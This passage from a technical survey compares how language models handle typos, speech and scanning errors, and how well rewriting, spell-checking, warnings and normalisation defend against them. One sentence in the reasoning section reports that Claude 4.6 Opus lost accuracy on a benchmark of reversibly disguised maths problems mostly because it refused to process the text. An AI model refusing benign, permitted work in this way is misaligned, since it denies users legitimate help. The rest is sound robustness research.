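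In another case it deleted "unfortunately" from the end of a favourable sentence about the director Sam Mendes, on the grounds that the word contradicted the rest. People write contradictory reviews, and a rewriter that removes the contradiction chooses the sentiment before the text reaches the classifier.

In paraphrase tasks, a repair can cause an error by erasing the difference between two texts. Suppose the first question is "Can a cold cause a sore ear?" and the second is "Can a cold cause a sore eyr?", where the intended word was "eye". The typo is one letter away from both "eye" and "ear". A rewriter given both questions together may well choose "ear" because it appears in the first, which turns two different questions into duplicates. Repairing each text separately would prevent this, but it would also remove useful context in the many cases where the two questions mean the same thing.

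Rewriting errors are most likely to change the label in entailment tasks, because the label depends on how two texts relate and the rewriter may change only one of them. In one of Moraffah and colleagues' news items, consumer prices had dropped as a sharp rise in energy costs reversed. TextFooler replaced "reversed" with "quashed". GPT-3.5 then wrote that prices fell "due to a significant increase in energy costs", the opposite of what had happened. BERT still labelled the item as business news, with a probability of 99.9%. In an entailment task with the hypothesis "Energy costs had stopped rising", the same rewrite would have changed the answer.

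Asking for coherent, logical text adds a risk, because some entailment pairs are meant to be inconsistent. If the premise dates the opening of a bridge to 1932 and the hypothesis dates it to 1923, the correct label is "contradiction". A rewriter could easily mistake the second date for a typo with two swapped digits and change it to 1932, which would turn the pair into an entailment.

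## Spell-checking, warning and self-repair compared on the same questions

Most tests of rewriting compare it only with no defence, so they don't show whether a spell-checker or a one-line warning would have worked as well. Zhu and colleagues tried all three on the same damaged questions from BoolQ and GSM8K. BoolQ's yes-or-no questions about a passage resemble an entailment task. GSM8K differs because the answer to a maths problem often depends on a number that appears only once.

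### Losses without a defence

The table gives accuracy in per cent when a tenth of the words are damaged. The results for the four open models come from three runs of 1,000 questions per dataset, and those for OpenAI's models from 100 questions per dataset.

| Model | BoolQ, clean | BoolQ, slips | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, slips | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 84.7 | 73.1 | 75.8 | 39.7 | 27.6 | 20.1 |
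| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.4 | 72.3 | 75.2 | 69.8 | 51.8 | 42.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.5 | 80.9 | 82.6 | 80.4 | 72.9 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 81.2 | 84.5 | 70.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 82 | 85 | 85 | 81 | 67 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 88 | 77 | 87 | 97 | 93 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 89 | 70 | 86 | 96 | 87 | 73 |

Keyboard slips did more harm than letter swaps on BoolQ in every row, and less harm on GSM8K. For all three OpenAI configurations, letter swaps did more harm on GSM8K than on any other task, but keyboard slips did at least twice as much harm on BoolQ as on GSM8K. BoolQ was not the most robust task for any of the three, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as the most robust of their four tasks and GSM8K as the most vulnerable, even for the OpenAI models.

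Accuracy falls quickly as more words are damaged. Llama 3.1 8B answered 77.6% of the BoolQ questions correctly with slips in 5% of the words, but 51.8% with slips in 30%, about the same as random guessing. Its GSM8K accuracy at the 30% level was 16.0%.

A larger model from the same family, Llama 3.3 70B, lost only one point on each task to keyboard slips, but it still lost 13 points on GSM8K to swaps. However, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 models and found that neither size nor instruction tuning consistently made them more robust. *LANTERN* (2026) also found no clear correlation between size and robustness.

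Short texts with a simple label can be less affected by corruption. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), typos and mixed noise lowered the score of Jev 1.13, a classifier tested through its interface, by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average when it sorted short user requests by intent. The choice of model still matters a great deal on such texts. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 open models. Qwen2 7B, the most accurate of them on clean text, lost almost nine times as much to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5 7B.

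### Does reasoning help?

Across Zhu and colleagues' four tasks, keyboard slips lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 14.7 points with reasoning on and 9.3 with it off. The model answered 303 of the 400 damaged questions correctly with reasoning on and 326 with it off. With reasoning off, it got 14 more right on HellaSwag, where it picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, and 7 more on BoolQ. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it got four more right with reasoning on. A difference of 23 in 400 is probably only just larger than chance would explain.

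Zhu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. This is a guess, because they don't examine any reasoning text from GPT-5.4, and other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning on 164 GSM8K problems. Typos from neighbouring keys lowered its score by 6.8 points without reasoning and 1.8 points with it. They left the numbers in each problem intact, which made the typos easier to overcome by reasoning. But that can't explain the different result for GPT-5.4 on BoolQ, where few answers should depend on arithmetic.

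GPT-5.4 can reason about distorted text when it knows how the text was distorted. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised competition mathematics problems in 13 reversible ways, such as spelling every word backwards, and stated the rule in the prompt. GPT-5.4's accuracy at its highest reasoning setting fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 8%, while some open models lost around half. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the text. Ordinary typos, by contrast, follow no stated rule, and some destroy information.

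Whether step-by-step reasoning helps with corrupted text also depends on the measure. When Zhu and colleagues made GPT-4o answer GSM8K problems directly, it got 42% right on clean text and 40% with swapped letters. With step-by-step reasoning, it got 90% and 70%. They count the larger loss from corruption, 20 points instead of 2, against reasoning, but a user whose inputs contain typos would still prefer 70% accuracy to 40%.

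OpenAI and its competitors have released newer models since GPT-5.4. Revise's *Which LLM is the best proofreader?*, a ranking the company updated in November 2026, includes GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but it measures how many planted errors a model finds and fixes. There seem to be no published tests of how well these models classify damaged text, or of whether they still need a defence.

### Three defences on 100 questions

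Zhu and colleagues compared the defences on Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 questions from each dataset with a tenth of the words damaged. For self-correction, which they call self-repair, Llama rewrote the text before answering.

They report recovery percentages. Because each set has 100 questions, these convert directly into correct answers:

| | BoolQ, slips | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, slips | GSM8K, swaps |
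|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 83 | 83 | 81 | 81 |
| Damaged, no defence | 73 | 73 | 65 | 67 |
| Spell-checker | 76 | 72 | 67 | 63 |
| Warning | 58 | 65 | 61 | 60 |
| Self-correction | 13 | 11 | 73 | 67 |

The spell-checker's 30% recovery on BoolQ with keyboard slips amounts to three questions. Even if it corrected three answers and spoiled none, three changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four. With swapped letters it lost one question on BoolQ and four on GSM8K, and its net change across all four results is zero. Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to swapped letters that match the wrong dictionary word. That may well happen, but chance alone could explain differences this small.

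The warning reduced the number of correct answers by 34 over the four columns, so the harm is probably real, and it is surprisingly large. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are yes, so a model that ignored the passage and always answered yes would have done slightly better than the 58 correct answers in the first column. A reminder about typos should not do this much harm unless it also disturbed the way the model answered. Zhu and colleagues don't print the warning's wording. They also give no figures for any of the three defences on clean text, which would have shown whether the warning was harmful in itself.

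Self-correction had the most extreme results. On GSM8K with keyboard slips, it gained eight questions, making up half the loss from the corruption, the best result in the table apart from clean text. On BoolQ, it lost 60 questions in one test and 62 in the other. The 60-question drop, from 73 to 13, is too large to be sampling error.

They then replaced the rewriter with Llama 3.3 70B, using different questions and a different prompt. Llama 3.1 8B apparently still answered the questions.

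| | BoolQ, slips | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, slips | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 79 | 79 | 69 | 69 |
| Damaged, no rewriting | 72 | 71 | 48 | 49 |
| Rewritten by the 70B model | 80 | 71 | 48 | 49 |

On BoolQ with slips, the larger model recovered everything, although the gain was only eight questions. The total didn't change in the other three conditions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the size of the rewriter is not the problem. But the collapse on BoolQ disappeared when the larger model did the rewriting, so either its size or the new prompt made a large difference there.

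The unchanged totals are surprising. If a rewrite changes the model's answer on 20 questions, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, gains and losses cancel exactly about 18% of the time. Three such ties in a row have a probability of about one in 180. More likely, the rewriting changed few answers. That would be hard to explain on GSM8K with keyboard slips. When the 70B model solved such problems itself, it lost only one point in one sample of 100 and five in another. It could evidently interpret most of the damaged problems, yet its rewrites recovered none of the 21 answers the smaller model had lost.

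Clean accuracy on GSM8K also differs between the two tables, at 81% and 69% for the same model. This 12-point difference comes only from the sample and the prompt, but it is larger than most of the defences' effects. Results are therefore comparable only within each table.

### A larger comparison in Korean

*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* makes a similar comparison on 35,030 exam questions, enough to measure an effect of one point reliably. The corrector was KoGEC, a model trained to correct Korean grammar and spelling. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the typos came from hitting neighbouring keys, averaged over five levels of corruption.

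| Model | Clean | Damaged | Warning | KoGEC first | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 2.4B | 41.9 | 39.1 | 39.2 | 38.5 | 41.9 |
| EXAONE 7.8B | 47.2 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| A.X Light | 49.5 | 46.2 | 46.9 | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.5 | 46.8 | 45.8 | 46.3 | 47.9 |

Correcting the text with KoGEC lowered accuracy for all four models, by up to 1.2 points. KoGEC missed many errors because a typo within a Korean syllable often produces another valid syllable. When the text was heavily corrupted, KoGEC sometimes produced a fluent sentence with a different meaning. In one case, a question about "accounting information" became a question about "information".

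The warning changed accuracy by at most one point in either direction. Three of the four models gained more from step-by-step reasoning on clean questions than on these damaged ones.

A second test, on Korean mathematics problems, supports the suspicion that a warning can disturb the task itself. The warning lowered Qwen3 4B's accuracy on clean problems from 34.0% to 18.0%, but changed the other three models' accuracy by no more than 1.3 points. Testing it on only one of those three would have made it look harmless. KoGEC was useless on these problems because it returned empty or endlessly repeating text even when there was nothing to correct.

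### The attention explanation

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to the fragments produced when a corrupted word is split into tokens. These fragments are the wrong tokens, and they also draw attention away from the words that matter. In one GSM8K problem, keyboard slips lengthened the prompt from 48 tokens to 63, and the fragments received 67% of the attention in the middle layers. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly answered 14 on the clean problem, but on the corrupted version it answered 4, a number it had copied from the text.

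Zhu and colleagues call the share of attention on damaged tokens the diversion ratio. With errors in a tenth of the words, it averaged 7.7% for Llama, 9.6% for Mistral, 14.6% for Gemma and 24.1% for Qwen. Qwen and Gemma diverted the most attention but lost the least accuracy on BoolQ, 7.5 and 6.6 points, while Llama and Mistral each lost more than 11. On GSM8K, Llama diverted less attention than on BoolQ but lost more accuracy. They accept that the amount of diversion doesn't predict the damage, and argue that the damage depends on whether the rest of the text can replace the lost evidence.

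A control test used 500 GSM8K problems padded with neutral words to the length of the damaged versions, to separate the effect of splitting words from that of added length. Llama 3.1 8B solved 69.4% of the clean problems, 66.2% of the padded ones and 64.2% of those with keyboard slips. The difference between the last two is only ten problems, which could easily be chance. The model also solved more of the problems with swapped letters (68.2%) than of the padded ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the main results, in which the same amount of swapping lowered the same model's accuracy from 69.8% to 42.0%.

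Their statistical evidence is stronger. Among 4,160 questions that a model answered correctly before the text was damaged, the odds of a wrong answer after damage rose by a factor of 1.93 for each standard-deviation increase in splitting, or 2.84 after controlling for the number of added tokens. But the sample combines texts with 5% to 30% of their words damaged. A text with more fragments usually also has more unreadable words, so the regression can't show that splitting itself causes the errors.

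The most direct test was the experiment that restored clean attention and clean vectors, which used 100 GSM8K problems with swapped letters for each of the four models. Zhu and colleagues ran the model on the clean problem and stored its attention scores, the numbers that it converts into attention weights. They then ran it on the damaged problem and inserted the clean scores. The damaged text has more tokens, so they first matched each position $p$ in it to a position $\pi(p)$ in the clean text. The inserted score for the attention that position $p$ pays to position $q$ was

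$$S'_{pq}=S_{\pi(p)\,\pi(q)}-\log K_{\pi(q)}$$

where $S$ is the clean score and $K_{\pi(q)}$ is the number of fragments matched to the same clean token. Without the last term, a word split into three would receive three times its proper share of attention.

In a second condition, they kept the damaged run's attention but replaced the damaged tokens' vectors with clean ones. In a third, they replaced both the attention and the vectors. The table converts their recovery percentages into questions gained or lost.

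| | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost to corruption | 34 | 24 | 22 | 14 |
| Clean attention only | −14 | −6 | −13 | −23 |
| Clean vectors only | +19 | +6 | −6 | +3 |
| Both | +24 | +13 | +10 | −7 |

Clean attention alone significantly harmed every model except Mistral. Clean vectors alone significantly helped only Llama. In all four models, the two together did significantly better than the sum of their separate effects. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a coupling, in which attending to the right position doesn't help if the wrong word is there.

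Part of that result is almost inevitable, because the clean scores were computed for the clean words. The procedure itself also seems to cause harm. Restoring both the attention and the vectors should bring the model close to its clean run, yet this left 10 to 12 questions unrecovered in three models and made Qwen worse. Zhu and colleagues call the vector restoration approximate, because the damaged text keeps its extra positions and a clean vector may have to fill several of them. Some of the harm in the second row of the table may therefore come from forcing one text's attention pattern onto another.

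The experiment covered one task at one level of damage. There is no equivalent evidence for BoolQ, the task on which self-correction failed, because the gap there was too small to calculate a meaningful recovery percentage.

Even if the coupling is real, it can't explain that failure. A warning repairs neither kind of damage, but a rewriter that restores the right words repairs both, as a perfect spelling corrector would.

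### Why self-correction collapsed on BoolQ

Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall from 73 to 13 correct answers out of 100 to rewriting, which changed parts of the passage that the question depended on. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that has lost the relevant sentence could still get about 50 right by guessing, or about 38 by always answering no. If the model had guessed whenever it answered yes or no, 13 correct answers would imply that it gave only about 26 such answers in 100 replies.

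More likely, most replies contained no usable answer. The rewritten text may have lost the question or the instruction to answer yes or no, or the rewriter may have returned a comment instead of the passage, as small models do. When Chen and colleagues used Llama 3 to repair text, it sometimes returned only "(no output)". The fall to 1.4% on HumanEval in *CREME* may have had a similar cause. The paper by Zhu and colleagues includes neither the repair prompt nor any rewritten passages, so readers can't check what went wrong there.

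Rewriting seemed to help on short texts in other experiments, most of all in LLAMOS, although the evidence there is weak. BoolQ passages are longer, at about a hundred words compared with about twenty for a film review in SST-2, so the rewriter has five times as many chances to change something. It may also shorten a long passage. In Hu and colleagues' typing and speech experiments, a small model that compressed GSM8K problems removed nearly half of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 26 points, while keyboard slips lowered it by 4. But compression lowered accuracy by only one to three points on multiple-choice questions. The 70B model also had no trouble with BoolQ passages, so their length alone doesn't explain a 60-point loss.

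The prompts also differ. Agrawal and colleagues listed the words the model had to leave unchanged and gave three worked examples, while the LLAMOS prompt limits the rewriter to as few changes as possible. These restrictions should matter most for a small model, which is more likely to misunderstand a request to repair a text that contains a question.

The type of corruption also affects how much a rewriter can help. An attacker picks edits that change the predicted label, so almost any rewording may undo their effect, and many of the attacked texts are misclassified before rewriting. Random typos reduced the number of correct BoolQ answers by only ten, to 73. A perfect rewriter could therefore recover about ten answers, while one that spoiled a seventh of the correct answers would lose as many.

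A defender can avoid the worst of this by sending only the passage to the rewriter, then adding back the original question and answer format before classification. The length check by Yang, Nguyen and colleagues would also catch a rewriter that returned only "yes" or half the passage. Neither precaution would catch a passage of the right length with one wrong name.

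## Errors from typing, speech recognition and scanning

An attacker keeps the edits that change the label, and most programs that imitate typos choose words and letters at random. Errors in ordinary use arise differently, as when a typist leaves out a space, a speech recogniser writes "how well this affect" for "how will this affect", or a scanner reads "rn" as "m". Tests on artificial edits reliably predict performance on such text only if the edits resemble real errors in number and kind. Some odd spellings are deliberate, so correcting them can remove part of the meaning.

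### How artificial typos compare with real ones

Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, corrupted 3,822 short texts at five intensities. They judged the level at which typos alter just over a quarter of the words to be closest to real text. They cite one study in which about a quarter of the words in text messages had nonstandard spellings, and another in which about a quarter of the words on Twitter were missing from a dictionary.

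That level is probably too high for typos. Many odd spellings in text messages are deliberate abbreviations, and the Twitter study also found that 17% of words in edited English were missing from the dictionary, most of which must be names and rare words. *MultiLexNorm++* (Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of social media posts in which annotators put informal words into standard spelling. They changed only 6.9% of the words in the English posts. Zhu and colleagues' experiments usually put typos in a tenth of the words, which may already be more than an average English post contains.

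The task can matter more than the amount of damage to the text. In Ryu and colleagues' test, a model read answers to questions about which of two people fits a stereotype, and had to decide whether each answer picked one of them or neither. Typos, informal spellings and missing punctuation together altered 47% of the words, yet GPT-5.4 changed its decision on only 2.1% of the texts, so its accuracy can't have fallen by more than 2.1 percentage points. On BoolQ, keyboard slips in a tenth of the words lowered its accuracy by at least 11 points.

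Llama 3.1 8B changed 12.3% of its decisions. More than a third of these changes were from one person to the other, and all the rest were from "neither" to one of the two. With typos alone, it switched from "neither" to one of the two people 240 times and in the opposite direction twice. Anyone using it to count biased texts would count too many, and average accuracy would not reveal this. For GPT-5.4, the two directions were nearly balanced, at 30 and 24 switches.

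The kind of typo also matters on some tasks. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates typing errors on each language's keyboard. It replaces letters only with their neighbours in the same row, swaps two letters only if different hands type them, and never changes the first letter of a word, because slips there are rare. On average, people thought 10 of 15 English sentences with MulTypo's errors looked natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 from a program that doesn't account for keyboard layout.

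The table shows Gemma 3 4B's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the languages available for each task. The third row uses real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history.

| Source of typos | Entailment, 10% of words | Entailment, 40% | Mathematics, 10% | Mathematics, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard ignored | 56.3 | 48.8 | 46.9 | 26.0 |
| MulTypo | 55.8 | 49.3 | 53.8 | 42.7 |
| Wikipedia | 57.7 | 50.2 | 53.3 | 36.2 |

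The source of the typos made almost no difference on entailment, but on mathematics the least realistic typos did the most harm. One possible reason is that MulTypo never changes numbers, whether written as digits or words, and a model can't reconstruct a number once it is corrupted. Results on random typos may therefore predict the effect of realistic typos fairly well on entailment but exaggerate the damage on arithmetic.

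### Differences between tasks and languages

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, collected the Wikipedia misspellings from edits that replaced a word with another one letter different. They used these misspellings to corrupt test sets for nine fine-tuned models. Accuracy fell by 4.4 to 6.5 points on entailment but by less than one point on sorting short requests by intent. Entailment items are about three times as long, so each contained more errors. In the MulTypo experiments, entailment held up better than mathematics, which suggests that typos harm entailment more than intent sorting but less than mathematics.

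The two studies differ on how much English is affected compared with other languages. When MulTypo added typos to a tenth of the words, Gemma 3's average score fell by 9% to 12% in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi and Russian, by less than 3% in French and German, and not at all in English. In Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues' entailment test, most models' scores fell more in English than in any other language. The smallest model, mBERT, lost 10.6 points in English and 3.0 in Hindi.

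Neither comparison isolates the effect of the language. The MulTypo averages for Bengali include mathematics but not entailment, while those for Greek, where Gemma's score didn't fall either, include entailment but not mathematics. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues damaged 14% of the words in English but only 9% in Hindi, and mBERT was less accurate in Hindi to begin with, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

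### A separate pass to clean the text

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, made an early attempt to cover several sources of error at once. They disturbed 1,000 questions from MMLU in five ways:

- For speech errors, they ran a small speech recogniser on more than 1,000 hours of recordings with known transcripts. They then trained a language model to make the same kinds of mistake in written questions.
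- For scanning errors, they swapped characters within 36 groups of look-alikes.
- For grammatical errors, they trained a model on grammar-correction data with the input and output reversed.
- For typos, they mixed common misspellings, neighbouring keys and random letters.
- For distraction, they put an unrelated conversation before the question.

In a "re-pass", a language model first corrects the question and Mistral 7B then answers it. The tests of this method covered every disturbance except distraction. The table averages the results over four levels of damage and gives accuracy in per cent. The word error rate is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to restore the original, divided by the number of words in the original.

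| Errors | Word error rate | Uncorrected | Corrected by ChatGPT-3.5 | Corrected by Mistral 7B | Corrected by Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 46.6 | 45.1 |
| Speech | 23 | 46.1 | 49.0 | 47.6 | 44.6 |
| Scanning | 20 | 45.8 | 48.4 | 47.2 | 44.7 |
| Grammar | 13 | 48.0 | 49.9 | 48.4 | 44.4 |
| Typos | 20 | 45.6 | 49.6 | 47.2 | 44.2 |

ChatGPT-3.5 recovered the least of the loss for scanning errors (57%) and the most for typos (82%). Grammatical errors did the least harm, but they also affected the fewest words. Wang and colleagues consider scanning errors worse than speech errors at the same error rate, because a misheard word is usually still a real word and doesn't split into unusual tokens. Mistral's results support this only weakly. Its accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.3% when the scanning error rate increased from 25% to 35%, so differences of a point or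 two could be chance.

The open models corrected poorly because they changed more than the errors. Accuracy on questions rewritten by Llama 2 was about 44% to 45% whether the originals were damaged or clean, so most of the loss seems to come from the rewriting rather than from errors it missed. In one economics question, an American firm moves a factory to Brazil and the student has to say how this affects each country's GDP. Llama 2 returned only the sentence about the firm and dropped the question. In other cases it added invented content. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its weaker understanding of instructions, which is plausible, since the prompt included an instruction to output only the corrected text.

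Self-correction raised Mistral's score by an average of 1.2 points on damaged questions but lowered it by 3.8 on clean ones, so it improves the overall score only if at least about three-quarters of questions are damaged. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to check 500 real messages to chatbots and found typos, grammatical mistakes or irrelevant content in just over 40%.

They also trained a corrector with 1.1 billion parameters, but it failed to interpret the questions correctly. They attribute this to the model being too small, but smaller models, such as ATINTER with 220 million parameters, have learned to correct narrower kinds of error.

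### Correcting Hausa

Hausa, a West African language with about 80 million speakers, has letters that many keyboards lack, such as ɗ and ƙ, so people often type d and k instead. They also leave out spaces, which can reverse the meaning. "Abincin ba shi da daɗi" means "the food is not delicious", but without the space between "ba" and "shi" it means "food bought on credit is delicious".

In *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts*, Wali and Nisioi (2025) modelled their artificial errors on about 10,000 tweets. They flagged words missing from a Hausa word list and measured how many letters separated them from similar words. They then damaged clean sentences with nine operations, such as deleting a space, replacing a special letter or doubling a character, and adjusted each operation's probability until the distances resembled those in the tweets. With the final settings, they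 removed 15% of spaces and replaced 2% of special letters. This method matches the size of real errors, but different mixtures of errors could give the same distances.

The resulting text was heavily damaged, with a word error rate of 50%, partly because a missing space counts as two errors. In *MultiLexNorm++*, the share of words that annotators changed ranges from 5% in Thai to 47% in Indonesian.

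Wali and Nisioi treated correction as translation from damaged into clean Hausa. They fine-tuned several models on more than 400,000 sentence pairs and preferred M2M100, a translation model with 418 million parameters, which reduced the word error rate to 7.9%. GPT-5.1, which was prompted but not fine-tuned, reduced it to 27.1%. GPT-5.4 then performed several tasks on the original, damaged and corrected text, including named-entity recognition (marking people, places and organisations).

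| Task | Original | Damaged | Corrected | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (accuracy, %) | 73 | 64 | 66 | 22% |
| Exam questions (accuracy, %) | 79 | 74 | 76 | 40% |
| Mathematics (accuracy, %) | 58 | 49 | 49 | 0% |
| Named entities (F1) | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 40% |

Correction nearly doubled the score for named entities, but the damage was so severe that this recovered only 40% of the loss. The task requires the exact boundaries of each name, and a missing space joins a name to the word beside it. The corrector was good at separating them, for example turning "AnhaifiAbubakar Malami" back into "An haifi Abubakar Malami" ("Abubakar Malami was born").

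Entailment depends more on meaning than on word boundaries. GPT-5.4 could probably already read many of the joined words, so restoring the spaces helped it less. Errors that changed the meaning were harder to correct. Wali and Nisioi observe that the corrector tends to leave a misspelling alone if the phrase still makes sense, even when the meaning is wrong. The corrector also introduced errors, such as changing "Dukena Courland", a reference to the Duke of Courland with a missing space, to a phrase about "all of Courland", because "duk" is Hausa for "all".

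An entailment item also has two texts that can be corrupted, the premise and the hypothesis. A native speaker judged 72% of 500 corrected samples correct. At that rate, the corrector would restore both texts in only about half of all pairs. It would be least likely to restore the most heavily damaged pairs, which GPT-5.4 was most likely to get wrong.

The two-point gain on entailment may not be real. On 100 law questions, GPT-5.4 scored 79% with the original text and 82% with the corrected text. Correction should not improve on the original, so a difference of that size can only be chance or luck with the wording. In a separate test on the sentiment of Hausa tweets, a fine-tuned classifier scored 78% with or without correction.

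Cleaning real errors with a careful prompt doesn't always improve performance on later tasks. In *Automatic normalization of noisy technical reports with an LLM*, Maarouf and Tanguy (2025) had a language model clean real reports of technical faults and told it to preserve their structure and specialised vocabulary. Some prompts produced text that was satisfactorily close to the correct version when compared letter by letter, but cleaning slightly lowered performance on the labelling task that followed.

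### Putting informal words into standard spelling

Much of the unusual spelling on social media is abbreviation or slang. Lexical normalisation replaces each such word with its standard form, so the Indonesian "smg" becomes "semoga" ("hopefully"). Buaphet and colleagues tested four language models on this in 17 languages and language mixtures. Their main measure is the error reduction rate:

$$\text{ERR}=100\times\frac{\text{right changes}-\text{wrong changes}}{\text{words that needed changing}}$$

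A program that changes nothing scores zero, and one that makes more wrong changes than right ones scores below zero. The table compares two of the models with a lookup table, which gives each word its most frequent replacement in the training data. The last column shows a combined system in which a small trained model picks out the informal words, the lookup table replaces the clear cases, and GPT-4o replaces the rest.

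| Language | Lookup table | Llama 3.3 70B alone | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with detector and lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64.9 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 69.4 |
| Vietnamese | 75.6 | 35.2 | 72.2 | 80.0 |
| Japanese | 5.8 | 6.8 | 20.5 | 22.5 |
| Korean | 6.4 | −19.3 | −12.2 | −8.7 |
| Average of all 17 | 38.3 | 32.4 | 49.1 | 53.5 |

In English, the lookup table beat GPT-4o used alone. The combined system's most common mistake was choosing the wrong standard word, followed by changing words that needed no correction. The detector limited the second kind of mistake and reduced the number of tokens by 95%, so running all 17 test sets through GPT-4o cost about $9.30. Newer models may well do better, but a list of known abbreviations is a cheap and strong option for English posts.

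Every language model made the Korean text worse. Buaphet and colleagues attribute this partly to missing cultural context and to emotional nuance in the informal words.

### When the spelling is part of the message

That nuance matters in a sentiment task. *Sentiment Analysis of German Twitter* (2019) cites the argument that people lengthen words on purpose, as in "soooooo strong", and that such words are a sign of opinion. In "The sequel is fiiine", it is mainly the extra vowels that show the reviewer was unimpressed, so a cleaner that changes the word to "fine" makes the review read as mildly positive.

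Measured cases of harm from text cleaning are harder to find. *A Fast Randomized Algorithm for Massive Text Normalization* (2021) reports that two earlier cleaners, one of them by Norvig, did not improve sentiment classification of tweets, and attributes this to the mismatch between Twitter style and formal writing. The lack of improvement does not show that the cleaners did harm.

Kondo, Teramen and colleagues (2025), in *Text Normalization for Sentiment Analysis in Japanese Social Media*, tested 33 kinds of normalisation separately. They edited 6,000 posts by hand and fine-tuned BERT to predict sentiment on a five-point scale, using labels from the people who wrote the posts. Agreement between predictions and labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, rose from 0.511 on the original posts to 0.589 after all the edits. Standardising words that writers had spelled as they pronounce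 them was the only kind of edit that lowered the score, to 0.509. Kondo and colleagues suggest that these spellings express emotion.

A fall of 0.002 is too small to support that claim. Restoring censored words took only 16 edits in 6,000 posts but appeared to raise the score by 0.016, so chance differences in this experiment must be much larger than 0.002. Shortening repeated characters raised the score to 0.525, although the editors kept two of each repeated symbol, which preserved a little of the emphasis.

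A cleaner also can't be expected to match the gain from editing by hand, because the editors interpreted some of the sentiment for the classifier. They replaced emoticons with labels such as "joy", chosen from the context, and added missing words, in one case a statement that the writer had regrets. A model trained on their edits raised the score only to 0.522. It turned a slangy post calling the voice actor Hiro Shimono cute into "I am not going to work", and the classifier changed its answer from negative to very negative. The writer had labelled the post very positive.

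*ViDia2Std* (2026) offers stronger evidence of harm, though from dialect rather than emphasis. It describes a system that rewrites Vietnamese dialect as standard Vietnamese before an existing sentiment model classifies it. Rewriting corrected more errors than it caused overall, but on positive texts it caused 28 and corrected 12. If corrections and new errors were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 60. The classifier had not been retrained on the rewritten text, so this test is closer to black-box use than the Japanese experiment.

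Telling the rewriter to preserve the writer's style helps only partly. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compares 300 personal narratives with versions rewritten by three language models, using 13 markers of style. The markers shifted by an average of 1.11 standard deviations when the prompt asked for general improvement, and by 0.76 when it asked the model to preserve the writer's voice. A prompt that asks only for spelling corrections might change less, but the result would still depend on whether the model treats "fiiine" as a mistake.

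## Whether recovered accuracy means recovered meaning

Changing "fiiine" to "fine" removes the reviewer's irony, but if the same review also complains about the acting, the classifier will probably still label it negative, which counts as a success when only accuracy is measured. Most experiments on purification check only the label, so their results depend partly on how often a model can get the right label from a text that has lost some of its meaning.

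### Classifying sentences without their nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models and several fine-tuned classifiers on GLUE tasks and on ANLI, an entailment dataset whose hypotheses people wrote to fool strong models. They altered test items by removing every word of one class, such as nouns or verbs, by shuffling the words, or by removing the premise. These changes go beyond text corruption, because human readers in earlier work found many such items difficult or impossible to label.

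Their main measure is the share of above-chance performance that survives:

$$R=100\times\frac{s_{\text{damaged}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}$$

where $s$ is the model's score and $c$ is the score from guessing. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, labelled 89.3% of MNLI pairs correctly, and 69.8% after losing every noun. Guessing among three labels gives 33.3%, so it kept about 65% of its above-chance accuracy, or 70% after a correction for its growing preference for one label. The table gives corrected values of $R$.

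| What the model receives | Qwen3.8 27B, MNLI | Qwen3.8 27B, ANLI | OLMo 3 32B, MNLI | OLMo 3 32B, ANLI | GPT-4o, MNLI | GPT-4o, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No numbers | 97 | 68 | 98 | 71 | – | – |
| No adjectives | 78 | 70 | 82 | 72 | 79 | 75 |
| No verbs | 74 | 60 | 79 | 49 | 71 | 64 |
| No nouns | 63 | 29 | 70 | 19 | 56 | 26 |
| Words in random order | 46 | 15 | 52 | 2 | 46 | 26 |
| Only nouns and verbs | 34 | 17 | 38 | 8 | 31 | 25 |
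| Hypothesis only | 27 | 15 | 39 | 30 | 26 | 37 |

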